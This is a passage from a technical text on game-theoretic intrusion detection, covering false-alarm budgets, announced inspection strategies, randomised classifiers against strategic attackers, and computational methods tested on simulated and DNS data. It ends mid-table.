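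In the solution to the employee's zero-sum game, the best test flags medium and large uploads equally often. For false-alarm rates α up to 10%, each additional percentage point of false alarms raises the detection rate by four points, so the miss rate is β(α) = 1 − 4α.

### How strict a test has to be

An honest employee expects a payoff of −*h*α, and a thief expects β − *b*(1 − β). The two are equal when the detection rate is

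1 − β = (1 + *h*α)/(1 + *b*).

At a higher detection rate, the employee does better by staying honest than by stealing. If false alarms did not hurt the employee, the company would need a detection rate of 1/(1 + *b*), or 20% here. False alarms raise the required rate because they make honesty less attractive.

Putting in the numbers gives 4α = (1 + α)/5, so α is 1/19, or about 5.3%. The monitor then flags 53% of medium and large uploads and detects 21% of thefts. That is enough to make the employee indifferent between stealing and not stealing, because dismissal is four times as bad as a successful theft is good.

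How many innocent people the company accuses depends heavily on the quality of its test. A company that raised alarms at random, without looking at the uploads, would flag thieves no more often than honest employees, so by the same calculation it would need a false-alarm rate of 25%.

### Why some violations remain

Suppose the company and the employee choose simultaneously. If the employee were certain to be honest, the company would do best to flag nothing, and the employee could then steal safely. If the employee were certain to steal, the company would flag everything, and the employee would do better to be honest. So in equilibrium the employee steals with some probability *q* between 0 and 1.

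This probability has to make the company content with a false-alarm rate of 5.3%. One more percentage point of false alarms detects four more points of thefts, and each detection reduces the company's loss from 1 to 0.5. The company has no reason to change the rate when

*q* × 4 × 0.5 = (1 − *q*) × 0.1,

which gives *q* = 1/21, or 4.8%. In general, *q*/(1 − *q*) = *e*/(*s*(1 − *a*)), where *s* is the number of extra detections per extra false alarm.

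The employee's payoffs do not appear in this formula. If the employee's loss from dismissal were 9 instead of 4, the company could halve its false-alarm rate to 2.6%, but the employee would still steal 4.8% of the time. (If the miss-rate curve bends smoothly, *s* is higher at lower false-alarm rates, so a harsher penalty does reduce violations somewhat.) The inspector's payoffs can have a very large effect. Avenhaus and Zamir computed equilibria for a two-period game in which the operator of a plant can abandon a diversion halfway. When they raised the inspector's loss from an alarm from 0.1 to 0.9, the false-alarm rate stayed between 15% and 16%, but the probability of a diversion rose from 6% to 84%, because the operator knew the inspector was reluctant to raise alarms and took advantage of it.

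### Announcing the test

Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, proposed that the inspector may announce a randomised strategy in advance. The inspectee cannot do the same, because someone who has promised to obey a rule cannot openly threaten to break it. This arrangement became known as inspector leadership. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, studied a version in which the inspector first states which observations will raise an alarm. The inspectee then decides whether to comply, and neither can change course afterwards.

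The company in the example announces the same test as before, with a false-alarm rate of 1/19, and the employee responds by staying honest. For 1,000 employees whom the monitor tests once each, the expected results are:

| | Simultaneous moves | Announced test |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts | 48 | 0 |
| Detected thefts | 10 | 0 |
| False alarms | 50 | 53 |
| Company's loss per employee | 0.048 | 0.005 |
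| Employee's expected loss | 0.053 | 0.053 |

A leader does at least as well as in simultaneous play if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and here the company does nine times better with the same test. When both move simultaneously, the employee must sometimes steal in equilibrium, because otherwise the company would have no reason to keep testing. A binding announcement commits the company to testing even if the employee never steals.

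At a rate of exactly 1/19, the employee is indifferent between stealing and complying. Stealing at this point cannot be part of an equilibrium. The company would lose 0.89 if the employee were certain to steal, and could reduce this to just over 0.005 by making the test very slightly stricter. It would then want the rate to be as close to 1/19 as possible without reaching it, but there is no closest rate. The company therefore has a best choice only if the employee complies when indifferent. Avenhaus and Zamir recall a proof, from earlier work with Okada, that the leadership game has no other equilibrium.

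They also point out that an indifferent inspectee is not really deterred, so they recommend a slightly stricter test in practice. At a false-alarm rate of 6%, the expected payoff is −0.20 for theft and −0.06 for honesty. The stricter test reduces the company's expected payoff by less than 0.001 per employee.

A larger margin also protects against mistakes about what the inspectee wants. This matters because, as Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, acknowledge, analysts can often estimate the payoffs only very roughly or not at all. The next table shows how large an employee's gain from an undetected theft can be before a given test no longer deters it:

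| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 21% | 1.0 |
| 6% | 24% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 40% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 47% | 3.1 |

Raising the false-positive limit from 6% to 10% more than doubles the gain the company can deter. Beyond 10%, the monitor also has to flag small uploads, which are weak evidence of theft, so additional false alarms add much less deterrence.

*Inspector Leadership* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) notes that inspectees comply in the vast majority of real cases. That fits the leadership model better than the simultaneous one, although states and employees also have other reasons to obey rules. Arms control officials have often criticised game theorists for assuming that a state might break a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that showing compliance is an equilibrium requires working out the consequences of a violation.

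An inspector who announces a strategy in advance can deter violations only while inspections remain. Von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2016) studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods and whose visits the inspectee can observe. Suppose there are two days and one inspection, and the inspectee wants to commit a single violation, worth 1 if undetected and −1 if detected. Inspecting on the first day with probability 1/3 makes the inspectee indifferent between violating and acting legally that day. If the inspector announces this probability, the inspectee acts legally on the first day. But one time in three, the inspector uses up the inspection that day, and the inspectee can safely commit the violation on the second.

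### The false-alarm rate as an instrument

With a false-positive budget, somebody else sets the limit and the defender uses all of it. An inspector who leads instead chooses the false-alarm rate for its effect on the inspectee, who is deterred only once the rate reaches a threshold. In the employee example, the company's loss falls only from 1 to 0.89 as the rate rises towards 5.3%. At 5.3% the loss drops to 0.005, and then it rises slowly with the number of false alarms. An external budget of 4% would therefore be nearly useless, and one of 10% would be almost twice what the company needs.

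The original upload example, with rewards of 1, 5 and 10, shows how the inspection rate needed for deterrence depends on the penalty. Suppose a detected attacker now loses *L*, staying honest brings 0, and false alarms do not hurt the honest user. An upload worth *R* is then no better on average than staying honest if the monitor inspects it with probability at least *R*/(*R* + *L*).

| Penalty *L* | Small inspected | Medium inspected | Large inspected | False-positive rate |
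|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9% | 33% | 50% | 11.7% |
| 26.4 | 4% | 16% | 27% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 1% | 5% | 9% | 1.4% |

With a 5% budget, the defender can deter every attack if the penalty is at least about 26. Unlike the classifier that limits the attacker to 2.63, the one that deters every attack must also inspect small uploads, but it can inspect medium and large ones at much lower rates because of the penalty. If the penalty is 100, the defender can leave most of the budget unused. If it is 10, a 5% budget cannot deter the attacker, who can still expect a payoff of 0.76.

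Deterrence can work only where the attacker faces a large enough penalty. An employee has a job to lose, but an intruder in another country may lose little more than access to one computer. In the password-guessing game of Lisý and colleagues, the attacker also stays away only when the penalty is high enough.

When both players move simultaneously, violations still occur only because false alarms harm the inspector. A defender who loses nothing from false alarms within the false-positive limit has no reason to relax the test when everyone complies. If the limit allows a test strict enough to deter attacks, compliance can then be an equilibrium even if the defender doesn't announce the test first.

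An obligation to inspect can have the same effect. Avenhaus and Krieger analyse a game in which the inspector must make one surprise inspection, with a fixed false-alarm rate, during a set period. A final inspection at the end of the period detects any violation. The longer a violation goes undetected, the more the inspectee gains. Suppose the period is a year, and the surprise inspection detects 80% of violations already under way and has a 5% false-alarm rate. Suppose also that the inspectee loses as much from a false alarm as it gains from a month of violation. By their formula, the inspector should choose a random date in the first six and a half months. The inspectee then complies if the penalty exceeds 5.4 months' gain. With only the final inspection, the penalty would have to exceed a full year's gain.

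Avenhaus and Krieger observe that medical and biological researchers fix the false-alarm rate by convention. In international safeguards, a false alarm can have serious consequences for both the inspector and the state, so they argue that the payoffs have to include false alarms.

### Whether the inspectee believes the announcement

Once everybody complies, the company would save money by secretly switching off the monitor. An employee who suspects this may steal. If the company announces a test with a 6% false-alarm rate, the employee is deterred only if they believe there is at least an 88% chance that the monitor is running. With a 10% rate, 53% is enough. A stricter test can therefore deter employees who are less sure that the monitor is on, but it causes more false alarms.

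A better remedy is to make it hard for the inspector to cut back on inspections. In safeguards, the international community does this by agreeing on the procedures and frequency of inspections and providing the budget for them. Avenhaus and Okada say that various international safeguards systems use the leadership principle. A company could have an outside auditor confirm that its monitor is running with the announced settings. The company must still keep the individual random draws secret, because the overall rate of checks did not deter the fare dodgers in Munich who recognised the inspectors.

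### False alarms when everyone complies

If deterrence works, every alarm is false. The company in the example accuses 53 of its 1,000 honest employees, three more than when some employees were stealing. The employees gain nothing from the announcement, since their expected loss is 0.053 in both cases, and the company receives the whole benefit. Staff who never find a thief may start to ignore alarms, which would end the deterrence.

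Compensation for false alarms helps both sides. If it covers the employee's whole loss, *h* is zero and the required false-alarm rate falls from 5.3% to 5%. A harsher penalty for theft also reduces the rate, but honest employees benefit only if the company investigates each alarm and clears the innocent. In that case, raising the penalty from 4 to 9 reduces an honest employee's expected loss from 0.053 to 0.026. If the company instead dismisses everybody who sets off an alarm, the same increase still lowers the false-alarm rate, from 6.3% to 3.2%, but raises an honest employee's expected loss from 0.25 to 0.29.

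Punishing the innocent as heavily as the guilty can also remove the reason to comply. In one version of their game, Avenhaus and Zamir assume that an alarm costs the operator the same whether or not there was a diversion. They find an additional equilibrium, called open conflict, in which the operator always diverts material and the inspector always raises an alarm. The operator loses nothing by diverting if he expects an alarm anyway, and raising an alarm is the inspector's best response when he expects a diversion.

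## What the attacker knows about the classifier

In Petrova and colleagues' model, the attacker knows the inspection probabilities but not the outcome of the random draw. Real intruders may know less if they have never studied the monitor, or more if they have stolen its settings or had many chances to test it.

### From ignorance to a leaked draw

In the upload example, the optimal classifier inspects 47% of medium uploads and 74% of large ones, while the detector that starts with the rarest events inspects 44% and 100%. An attacker can expect the following from a single upload:

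| What the attacker knows | Optimal classifier | Rarest events first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so sends a large upload | 2.63 | 0 |
| The inspection probabilities | 2.63 | 2.78 |
| The outcome of each draw | 4.42 | 3.22 |

An attacker who knows nothing may assume that all sizes are equally risky and send the most valuable one. If the defender could count on this, the best response would be the Neyman-Pearson test against large uploads. The optimal classifier limits this attacker to 2.63 but does not exploit the attacker's ignorance. The detector that flags the rarest events first does exploit it, and is only 0.15 worse than the optimal classifier against an informed attacker. It is therefore the better choice here unless more than about 95% of attackers know the probabilities. This assumes that ignorant attackers send large uploads and that no rare but worthless events use up the false-positive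 budget.

The Nash equilibrium applies to an attacker who hasn't seen the classifier but can work out what a rational defender would do, and it also gives 2.63. An attacker who knows the probabilities is the Stackelberg follower, and the guarantee is exact for this attacker.

The guarantee fails if the attacker sees each draw before acting. In 47% of draws the monitor will flag both medium and large uploads, so the attacker sends a small one and gets 1. In 26% it will flag only large ones, and the attacker gets 5. In the remaining 26% it will flag nothing, and the attacker gets 10. The attacker's average is 4.42. A defender who expects the draws to leak should flag large uploads every time and medium ones in four draws out of nine, as the rarest-first detector does. That limits the attacker to an average of 3.22, the lowest possible with an average false-positive rate of 5%.

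### Attackers who see where the sensors are

Lin and colleagues compare the same three levels of knowledge for sensors that guard routes through a network. In their example with one perfect sensor and two routes, the attacker gains 3 for each target reached and loses 1 each time it is caught, while the defender loses 1 for each target reached and gains 1 for each catch. An attacker who sees the sensor takes the other route and gets 3, and the defender gets −1. If the defender places the sensor by a secret coin toss, the attacker gains 1 on average from each route, so it tries both and gets 2, and the defender gets 0. In the zero-sum version of their game, where the order of moves makes no difference, the attacker can benefit only from seeing the actual layout.

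Hiding the layout also makes an attack harder to plan. If the attacker knows the layout, the chance of getting through undetected is the product of the chances of escaping detection on each stretch of the route. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a standard shortest-path program can find the best route. If the layout is hidden, the attacker has to average these products over all possible layouts. Lin and colleagues prove that finding the best route is then NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all large cases efficiently. On small networks, combining the routes that were best against individual layouts gave an optimal attack in 54% of 3,000 comparisons. A better search method succeeded in 99% of 1,000 comparisons, so a defender with a small network shouldn't rely on this difficulty.

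Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, study an intruder who is already inside a network and moves from one weak point to the next towards a valuable target. The defender returns at random times. In their experiments, the intruder has a 44% chance of completing at least two steps before the defender returns, and a 13% chance of completing at least five. The defender protects a fixed number of points with perfect sensors. The intruder may know exactly which points are protected, have only probabilistic beliefs about them, or know nothing.

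For the MiR100, a mobile warehouse robot, the best sensor placement was the same in all three cases. Its attack map has 16 points and few alternative routes, and many routes pass through one point. For Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable web application with 33 points and four largely separate ways in, the best placement depended on what the intruder knew. With five sensors, optimised placement reduced the intruder's chance of success to 9%, compared with 28% when the defender guarded the shortest path.

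A placement designed for a fully informed intruder also limits what less informed intruders can achieve. Kouam and Rass show that a placement designed for uncertain intruders does at least as well on average, but only if the defender has the right distribution of the intruders' beliefs.

The model allows only fixed sensor placements, on the grounds that administrators need clear instructions. An intruder who knows the defender's strategy therefore knows where every sensor is. In the six-point example, the intruder has two short routes that succeed 80% of the time and a long one that succeeds 35% of the time, and the defender has one sensor. Wherever the sensor is, a fully informed intruder can take an unguarded short route and succeed 80% of the time. If the defender secretly tossed a coin to choose which short route to guard, even an intruder who knew about the coin would succeed only 40%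 of the time.

### A fresh draw for each event or one at deployment

An attacker can learn from repeated attempts what the monitor will do next, depending on how often the monitor randomly chooses a new rule. Suppose two monitors use the optimal probabilities to choose whether to flag medium and large uploads, only large ones, or none. One chooses again for each upload, while the other chooses once, when the company installs it, and keeps that rule. An intruder who makes a single attempt expects the same result from either monitor, but the results differ if the intruder can try again, because earlier attempts give information about the fixed rule.

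| Intruder's situation | Fresh draw for each upload | One draw at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Makes one attempt | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| Continues until the first alarm, discounting each further upload by 10% (total) | 10 | 26.3 |
| Loses only the flagged uploads and continues indefinitely (average per upload) | 2.63 | 4.42 |
| Tries ten times to send one large upload (chance of success) | 95% | 26% |

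If the first alarm ends the attack and the monitor draws again for each upload, the best plan is still a stream of small uploads. If the monitor draws only once, an intruder who gets one large upload through knows that all later ones will get through too, and so has a 26% chance of a stream worth 100. If an alarm blocks only the upload that triggered it, the intruder can learn the whole rule by trying one large upload and one medium one, and is then as well off as an intruder who saw the draw.

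Fresh draws have a weakness, shown in the last row, because every attempt has a new chance of success. A large upload gets through after 3.8 attempts on average. A defender who uses fresh draws therefore needs to limit the number of attempts, for instance by disconnecting a computer after its first confirmed alarm. Making the draw depend on the file's content would give the same file the same verdict each time, but the intruder could change the file slightly before trying again.

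Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, tested how long a secret rule stays useful. They consider people who want a favourable decision, such as a loan, and can alter their data at a cost. In one set of experiments, applicants shared the decisions they received, with 5% of the reports wrong, and used them to work out which rule they faced. On credit card fraud data, a single secret decision tree at first did at least as well as a publicly known 50:50 mix of two trees, but within 100 shared reports it did worse. The mix kept its accuracy because even applicants who knew both trees couldn't tell which one they would face. On two other data sets, the secret tree had a much larger advantage at first, but lost it in the same way.

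### When a mix beats a single classifier

Vorobeychik and Li found that the value of randomising between two classifiers depends on the kind of attack. Let Δ be the share of ordinary inputs on which the two disagree, and *p* the probability of using the first. However many verdicts an attacker observes, the best single rule for predicting them is still wrong on a share Δ × min(*p*, 1 − *p*) of ordinary inputs. This error is largest when *p* is one half.

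In a targeted attack, the attacker designs an input to get past one of the two classifiers. The attack always succeeds if the defender uses that classifier, and succeeds with probability 1 − Δ if the defender uses the other. Against an equal mix, it therefore succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. With any other mix, the attacker can do better by targeting the classifier used more often, so the defender should use each half the time, even if one is much more accurate.

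But good classifiers seldom disagree. If one is wrong on 2% of inputs and the other on 3%, they disagree on at most 5%, and a targeted attack succeeds at least 97.5% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li conclude that classifiers that are more accurate on ordinary data do worse against targeted attacks, though they don't recommend using less accurate ones.

This result assumes that the classifiers are no more likely to disagree about the attacker's input than about an ordinary one. That assumption fails for the optimal classifier in the upload example. It mixes rules that agree on at least 90% of harmless uploads but disagree on medium and large uploads, which the attacker wants to send. A defender choosing classifiers to mix should therefore check how often they disagree about profitable attacks.

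When attacks are indiscriminate, as with much spam, randomising between classifiers usually doesn't help. The attacker disrupts a broad range of inputs whichever classifier is in use, so the defender should normally use the more accurate one. Vorobeychik and Li found exceptions, for example when the less accurate classifier is much harder to attack and randomising leads the attacker to target it.

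Geary and Gouk explain how a mix can discourage people from altering their data. Suppose an applicant values acceptance 2 more than rejection, but loses 1.5 by satisfying either of two rules and 3 by satisfying both. Against a single rule, the applicant loses 1.5 to gain 2. Against a 50:50 mix, satisfying one rule brings only half the chance of acceptance, worth 1, and satisfying both means losing 3 to gain 2, so the applicant does neither. If satisfying one rule meant losing only 0.5, the applicant would do so but would be accepted only half the time. An applicant who already satisfies one rule may also decide that the remaining half isn't worth the loss.

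A mix of two decision trees beat the best single tree by up to 13 percentage points on the fraud data, 15 on housing data and 8 on credit data. The gains appeared only when altering data was moderately hard, because nobody does it when it is very hard and everybody can satisfy both trees when it is very easy. Adding more trees helped little and sometimes reduced accuracy. Mixing can also harm qualified applicants if one of the rules rejects them.

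### Attackers who are still looking for the boundary

Some systems can refer a case for review instead of giving a verdict. In *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, Gaikwad (2026) asks which cases such a system should refer. In his example, a fraud filter accepts transactions with a risk score below a threshold and may refer 30% of ordinary ones. It can refer cases at random or those closest to the threshold.

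If the attacker already knows the threshold, referring the cases closest to it works better than referring cases at random. No transaction just below the threshold gets through, whereas random referral lets 70% of them pass, so an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. But referring the closest cases helps an attacker who is still looking for the threshold, because each referral reveals that the transaction was close to it. The attacker can find the threshold to within 1% with about seven well-chosen queries, compared with roughly a hundred typical transactions under random referral.

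The filter can apply random referral to a share λ of queries and referral near the threshold to the rest. An attacker who knows the threshold then needs 1/(0.7λ) attempts on average, or about three when λ is one half and 14 when it is one tenth. But a smaller λ can make the threshold easier to find.

Gaikwad proves that, for unfavourable combinations of classifier and data, random referral can slow a learning attacker by a factor that grows without limit as the required precision increases. This advantage may be smaller in practice. He acknowledges that in the fraud example an attacker who can choose any query can find the threshold just as quickly by using bisection on the verdicts alone. His fast method for more complex classifiers also relies on bisection, so a similar attack would probably work against random referral if the attacker repeated the unanswered queries.

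He tested a related kind of leak on seven classification tasks. Along with each verdict, the system returned the nearest input that would have received the opposite one, an explanation meant to help honest users. Attackers could use these explanations to copy the classifier with up to 200 times fewer queries than a published method that used verdicts alone.

Gaikwad also notes that attackers may be able to make a large number of queries. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three competitors had used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models in order to copy the models' abilities. It responded by looking for traffic patterns that would identify such use. A defender can similarly try to detect attackers probing its classifier.

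### When the defender doesn't know who is attacking

So far, the defender has known the attacker's payoffs. In Roussillon and Loiseau's model, the attacker can be one of several types. An attacker is of type *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and each type has its own gains *R*ᵢ(*f*) and losses *L*ᵢ(*f*). The defender knows these payoffs and probabilities but not which type is attacking. As before, each false alarm reduces the defender's payoff.

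To hold each type *i* to a payoff of *G*ᵢ, the defender extends the formula for a single type:

*c*(*f*) = max{0, maxᵢ (*R*ᵢ(*f*) − *G*ᵢ)/(*R*ᵢ(*f*) + *L*ᵢ(*f*))}.

The defender calculates how often each type would require an inspection and uses the highest rate. The classifier therefore depends on only one number per type, *G*ᵢ, however many events there are. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the defender can find an optimal classifier by choosing the *G*ᵢ that minimise the attackers' average payoff plus the loss from false alarms.

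The same formula works with a false-positive budget. In the upload example, suppose some intruders are patient and value every upload at 4, whatever its size. To reduce their payoff, the defender has to inspect small uploads, which make up 90% of harmless traffic. One percentage point of the budget used this way lowers a patient intruder's payoff by 0.044, while a point used against ordinary intruders lowers their payoff by 0.526. The defender should therefore ignore patient intruders unless they are about twelve times as common as ordinary ones.

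Roussillon and Loiseau found that attacker types benefit from being rare. They simulated two types with opposite preferences among 101 possible attacks. When the second type made up 5% of attackers, the defender had less reason to detect it, so that type could use more rewarding attacks. The first type likewise did better when it made up half of the attackers than when it was the only type.

Having so few parameters also makes the classifier easy to learn from data. In random games with four types of attacker and 19 yes-or-no features, which allow about 524,000 possible events, training on only 100 labelled examples gave a nearly optimal classifier. The defender didn't need to estimate how often harmless users produce each event, because the examples already reflect those frequencies.

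The defender can even start without past data and adjust the *G*ᵢ after each event. An attack by type *i* leads the defender to lower *G*ᵢ slightly, and a harmless event that the classifier might have flagged leads the defender to raise one of the values. Roussillon and Loiseau measure the result by its regret, the extra loss compared with the best fixed classifier, given that attackers would have responded to that classifier too. Over *T* events, the regret is at most

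*D*²√*T*/2 + (√*T* − ½)*K*²,

where *D* measures the range of possible values of the *G*ᵢ and *K* depends on the price of false alarms relative to what is at stake in an attack. Since the bound grows only with the square root of *T*, the average regret per event approaches zero.

If the defender instead learned a separate probability for each event, *D*² would equal the number of possible events. In the random games, the bound over 50,000 events would then be more than 1,000 per event, which is uninformative because no single loss exceeds 20. With one parameter per type, the bound is about 8 per event, which is still loose. In the simulations, however, the parameters approached their optimal values.

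The method requires the defender to learn after every event whether it was an attack and of which type, even if the classifier missed it. A bank often finds out when customers complain about payments they didn't make, but a company may never discover that an intruder copied a file. The model also assumes the real attacker belongs to one of the listed types.

### One misjudged reward

Suppose that the defender designs the classifier for rewards *R*(*f*), but the true rewards are *R*′(*f*). Since an inspected attack gets through with probability *V*/*R*(*f*), its expected payoff is

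*V* × *R*′(*f*)/*R*(*f*).

The attacker chooses the attack whose value the defender has underestimated most, in proportion, unless an uninspected one pays better. The effect of an error depends on its direction and on how common the event is:

| Misjudged upload | Believed reward | True reward | Attacker's payoff | Payoff if the defender had known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 | 20 | 5.26 | 2.70 |
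| Large | 20 | 10 | 2.70 | 2.63 |
| Medium | 5 | 10 | 5.26 | 5.00 |
| Medium | 10 | 5 | 5.00 | 2.63 |

Overestimating large uploads does little harm, because they are so rare that inspecting them more often uses hardly any of the budget. Underestimating them doubles the attacker's payoff, although the defender could have prevented this using very little of the budget. Overestimating medium uploads, by contrast, uses up budget that the defender needs for large ones, while underestimating them makes little difference because the budget is too small to inspect them much more often.

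A defender who is unsure of a reward can treat its two possible values as two types of attacker. If large uploads may be worth either 10 or 20, the defender should design for 20 when the probability of 20 is above about 3%. If medium uploads may be worth either 5 or 10, the defender should design for 10 only when the probability of 10 is above 90%.

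## Computing committed classifiers and testing them on data

The closed form for the optimal classifier no longer applies when the monitor records only the total of the intruder's and the user's uploads. The defender must then compute all the inspection probabilities together. This takes a few lines of arithmetic with three upload sizes but is difficult with several continuous measurements.

### A linear program on a grid

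Petrova and colleagues first divide the range of each measurement into *d* equal steps, which splits the feature space into a grid of cells. The unknowns are the inspection probability of each cell and the attacker's value *V*. A linear program finds the lowest *V* that satisfies a list of linear inequalities. There is one inequality for each attack *a*,

*R*(*a*) × Σ Pr(*o*|*a*)(1 − *c*(*o*)) ≤ *V*,

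and one for the budget,

Σ *p*(*o*)*c*(*o*) ≤ φ.

Both sums run over the cells *o*, and Pr(*o*|*a*) is the probability that attack *a* produces a record in cell *o*. Each *c*(*o*) must also lie between 0 and 1. Because an attacker can choose any point in a cell, the program uses the point that rewards the attacker most.

With inspection probabilities *s*, *m* and *l* for small, medium and large totals, the program for the upload example is to minimise *V* subject to

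- 0.9(1 − *s*) + 0.09(1 − *m*) + 0.01(1 − *l*) ≤ *V* (small attack)
- 5 × [0.9(1 − *m*) + 0.1(1 − *l*)] ≤ *V* (medium attack)
- 10(1 − *l*) ≤ *V* (large attack)
- 0.9*s* + 0.09*m* + 0.01*l* ≤ 0.05 (budget).

The answer is again 2.5. A medium attack produces medium and large totals in the same nine-to-one ratio as harmless users do. Each percentage point of false positives therefore lets the defender detect 10% of medium attacks, whether it flags medium or large totals, and five points let it detect half of them.

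A grid with *n* features and *d* steps per feature has *dⁿ* cells, and each cell adds one unknown and one inequality. With ten steps per feature, three features give 1,000 cells and ten features give ten billion. Each inequality may involve every cell, so the table of probabilities grows with the square of the number of cells. To keep the program manageable, Petrova and colleagues used 1,000 steps for one feature but only four steps per feature for five features.

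A coarse grid helps the attacker. The defender has to inspect everything in a cell with the same probability, and that probability must be low if the cell contains many harmless records. The attacker then picks the most rewarding point in the cell.

To reduce overfitting, Petrova and colleagues smooth the harmless records first, replacing each with a small cloud of probability around it.

### Adding strategies as needed

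Most classifiers and attacks are not part of the solution, so a program can try to generate only the useful ones. Double-oracle methods start with a few strategies for each side and solve that small game. Two routines, called oracles, then look for each side's best response to the other's current mix of strategies. The program adds these responses to the game, solves it again, and repeats these steps until neither side can improve. *DO-GAN* (2021) notes that this always reaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, although in the worst case it has to add every strategy.

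Šilhavý tested the method on simulated data with a false-positive limit of 1%. The initial game had to include a classifier that flags nothing, because without one there might be no way to meet the limit. With three features, a reward that rose linearly and deep enough decision trees, the method reached the exact value of 1.84 after 432 rounds. Neural networks did worse. With two features, the largest network was still at 2.38 after 657 rounds, compared with an exact value of 2.00.

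Standard training finds a classifier that separates the current attacks from harmless records, but that classifier isn't quite a best response under a false-positive limit. One that catches slightly fewer attacks with far fewer false alarms may be more useful, because the defender can use it more often.

The search for the best attack is a bigger obstacle. A table with 100 points per feature would take about 200 gigabytes for five features, and Šilhavý concludes that the method, as implemented, can handle at most three features. A poor search can also make a classifier look safer than it is. In one run, the search missed a narrow gap in the defence, and the program stopped at a value of 1.05 instead of the true 1.40. Adding the harmless records to the list of candidate attacks fixed this.

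*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) notes that finding the best attack on a randomised classifier is usually NP-hard, so researchers use approximations. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) studies a defender who must choose which security alerts to inspect, and trains each side's responses by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) stops the double-oracle process after a fixed number of rounds.

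### Training a neural network against its best attack

The second method of Petrova and colleagues does without a grid. A neural network takes the measurements of an event and returns the probability of inspecting it. Training repeats four steps:

1. Sample 256 random attacks per feature, improve each one through small changes that raise its expected payoff, and keep the best.
2. Measure the network's false-positive rate on harmless records.
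3. Adjust the network's weights slightly to reduce −E[log *c*(*f*)] + λ(false-positive rate − φ), where E is the average over the records that the chosen attack could produce.
4. Raise λ if the false-positive rate is above φ and lower it if the rate is below φ, but never let it fall below zero.

The first term in step 3 gets smaller as the network becomes more likely to detect the attack. The attack's reward doesn't appear there because the attack is fixed during this step. The logarithm helps keep training from stalling when the network's outputs get close to 0 or 1. The multiplier λ sets the penalty for false alarms, and the program adjusts it until the network meets the false-positive limit.

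Suppose that the network inspects half of all medium and large uploads and receives their true sizes as input. The best attack is a large upload, with an expected payoff of 5, so the next updates raise the inspection probability for large uploads. Once that probability passes 75%, a medium upload becomes the best attack, and the updates raise the inspection probability for medium uploads instead. Training thus pushes the attacker towards indifference, which is the defining property of the closed form.

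The process doesn't settle completely. In the DNS test described below, exploitability came close to its final value within about 250 rounds, but then kept rising whenever the false-positive rate fell, and vice versa. Many of the networks along the way exceed the budget, but Petrova and colleagues keep them all and look for the best pair to mix.

When a defender mixes two classifiers, the false-positive rate is the weighted average of their rates, and the attacker's best payoff is at most the weighted average of their exploitabilities. An attacker who could see which classifier was in use would get exactly that average by choosing the best attack against each, and hiding the choice cannot help the attacker.

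For example, the detector that flags the rarest events first is a mix of two rules. Four times in nine it flags all medium and large uploads, and otherwise only large ones. The two rules have exploitabilities of 1 and 5, so the attacker's payoff cannot exceed their weighted average, 3.22. The actual payoff is 2.78, because the attacker must choose one upload without knowing which rule applies. The program chooses the pair of rules and the weights that give the lowest upper bound within the budget. It stops training after 50 rounds in a row without a better combination of exploitability and false-positive rate.

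### Tests on simulated traffic

Petrova and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated harmless data in which each feature independently followed a bell curve. The attacker's reward was the sum of the features, and the false-positive limit was 5%. They used half the data for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for testing.

When the monitor observes attacks exactly, bisection on the closed form gives the optimum almost exactly, so each classifier's regret, the percentage by which its exploitability exceeds the optimum, can be measured. The neural network's average regret was 6.46% with 20 features, while the linear program's was already above 15% with five. In the upload example, a regret of 6.46% would raise the attacker's payoff from 2.63 to 2.80.

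The false-positive rates in the next table are for the harder case, in which the monitor receives only totals. The figures after the ± signs show how much the rates varied.

| Features | Steps per feature (linear program) | Time, linear program | Time, neural network | False positives, linear program | False positives, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 s | 54 min | 5.3% ± 1.1 | 5.2% ± 0.7 |
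| 2 | 80 | 5.6 s | 62 min | 4.5% ± 1.2 | 4.8% ± 0.9 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 min | 80 min | 6.7% ± 2.3 | 5.5% ± 0.6 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 min | 99 min | 4.2% ± 1.7 | 5.1% ± 0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 31 min | 99 min | 4.7% ± 5.6 | 4.9% ± 0.4 |
| 10 | – | over 24 hours | 3.5 hours | – | 5.1% ± 0.3 |

With one or two features, the linear program gives similar results in a few seconds. With more features, it needs such a coarse grid that its exploitability and false-positive rate become unreliable. The neural network took just over 14 hours with 20 features. With three features, it already spent more than 93% of its time searching for the best attack.

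Both methods aim for a 5% false-positive rate without a safety margin, so a defender with a strict limit would have to add one, for example with the order-statistic rule.

The regret of 6.46% comes from the case with a known optimum, where the defender could use the closed form instead of a neural network. When the monitor saw only totals, the neural network was less exploitable than the linear program, but the optimum for that case is unknown, so we can't tell how close the network came to it.

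The exploitability estimate becomes less reliable as the number of features grows. Petrova and colleagues based it on 2,000 random attacks per feature, or 40,000 for 20 features. A regular grid of 40,000 points in 20 dimensions would have fewer than two values per feature. A real attacker who searched more cleverly might find a better attack.

### Smuggling data out through DNS queries

They also trained a network on 20,000 real DNS queries. They grouped the queries to each domain into 20-second intervals and measured three features: total length, total entropy and the number of special symbols. The attacker's reward was total length multiplied by total entropy.

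The comparison included four standard anomaly detectors. The last column of the table follows from dividing the expected payoff by the reward.

| Detector | Attacker's best expected payoff | Reward if undetected | Chance of escaping |
|---|---|---|---|
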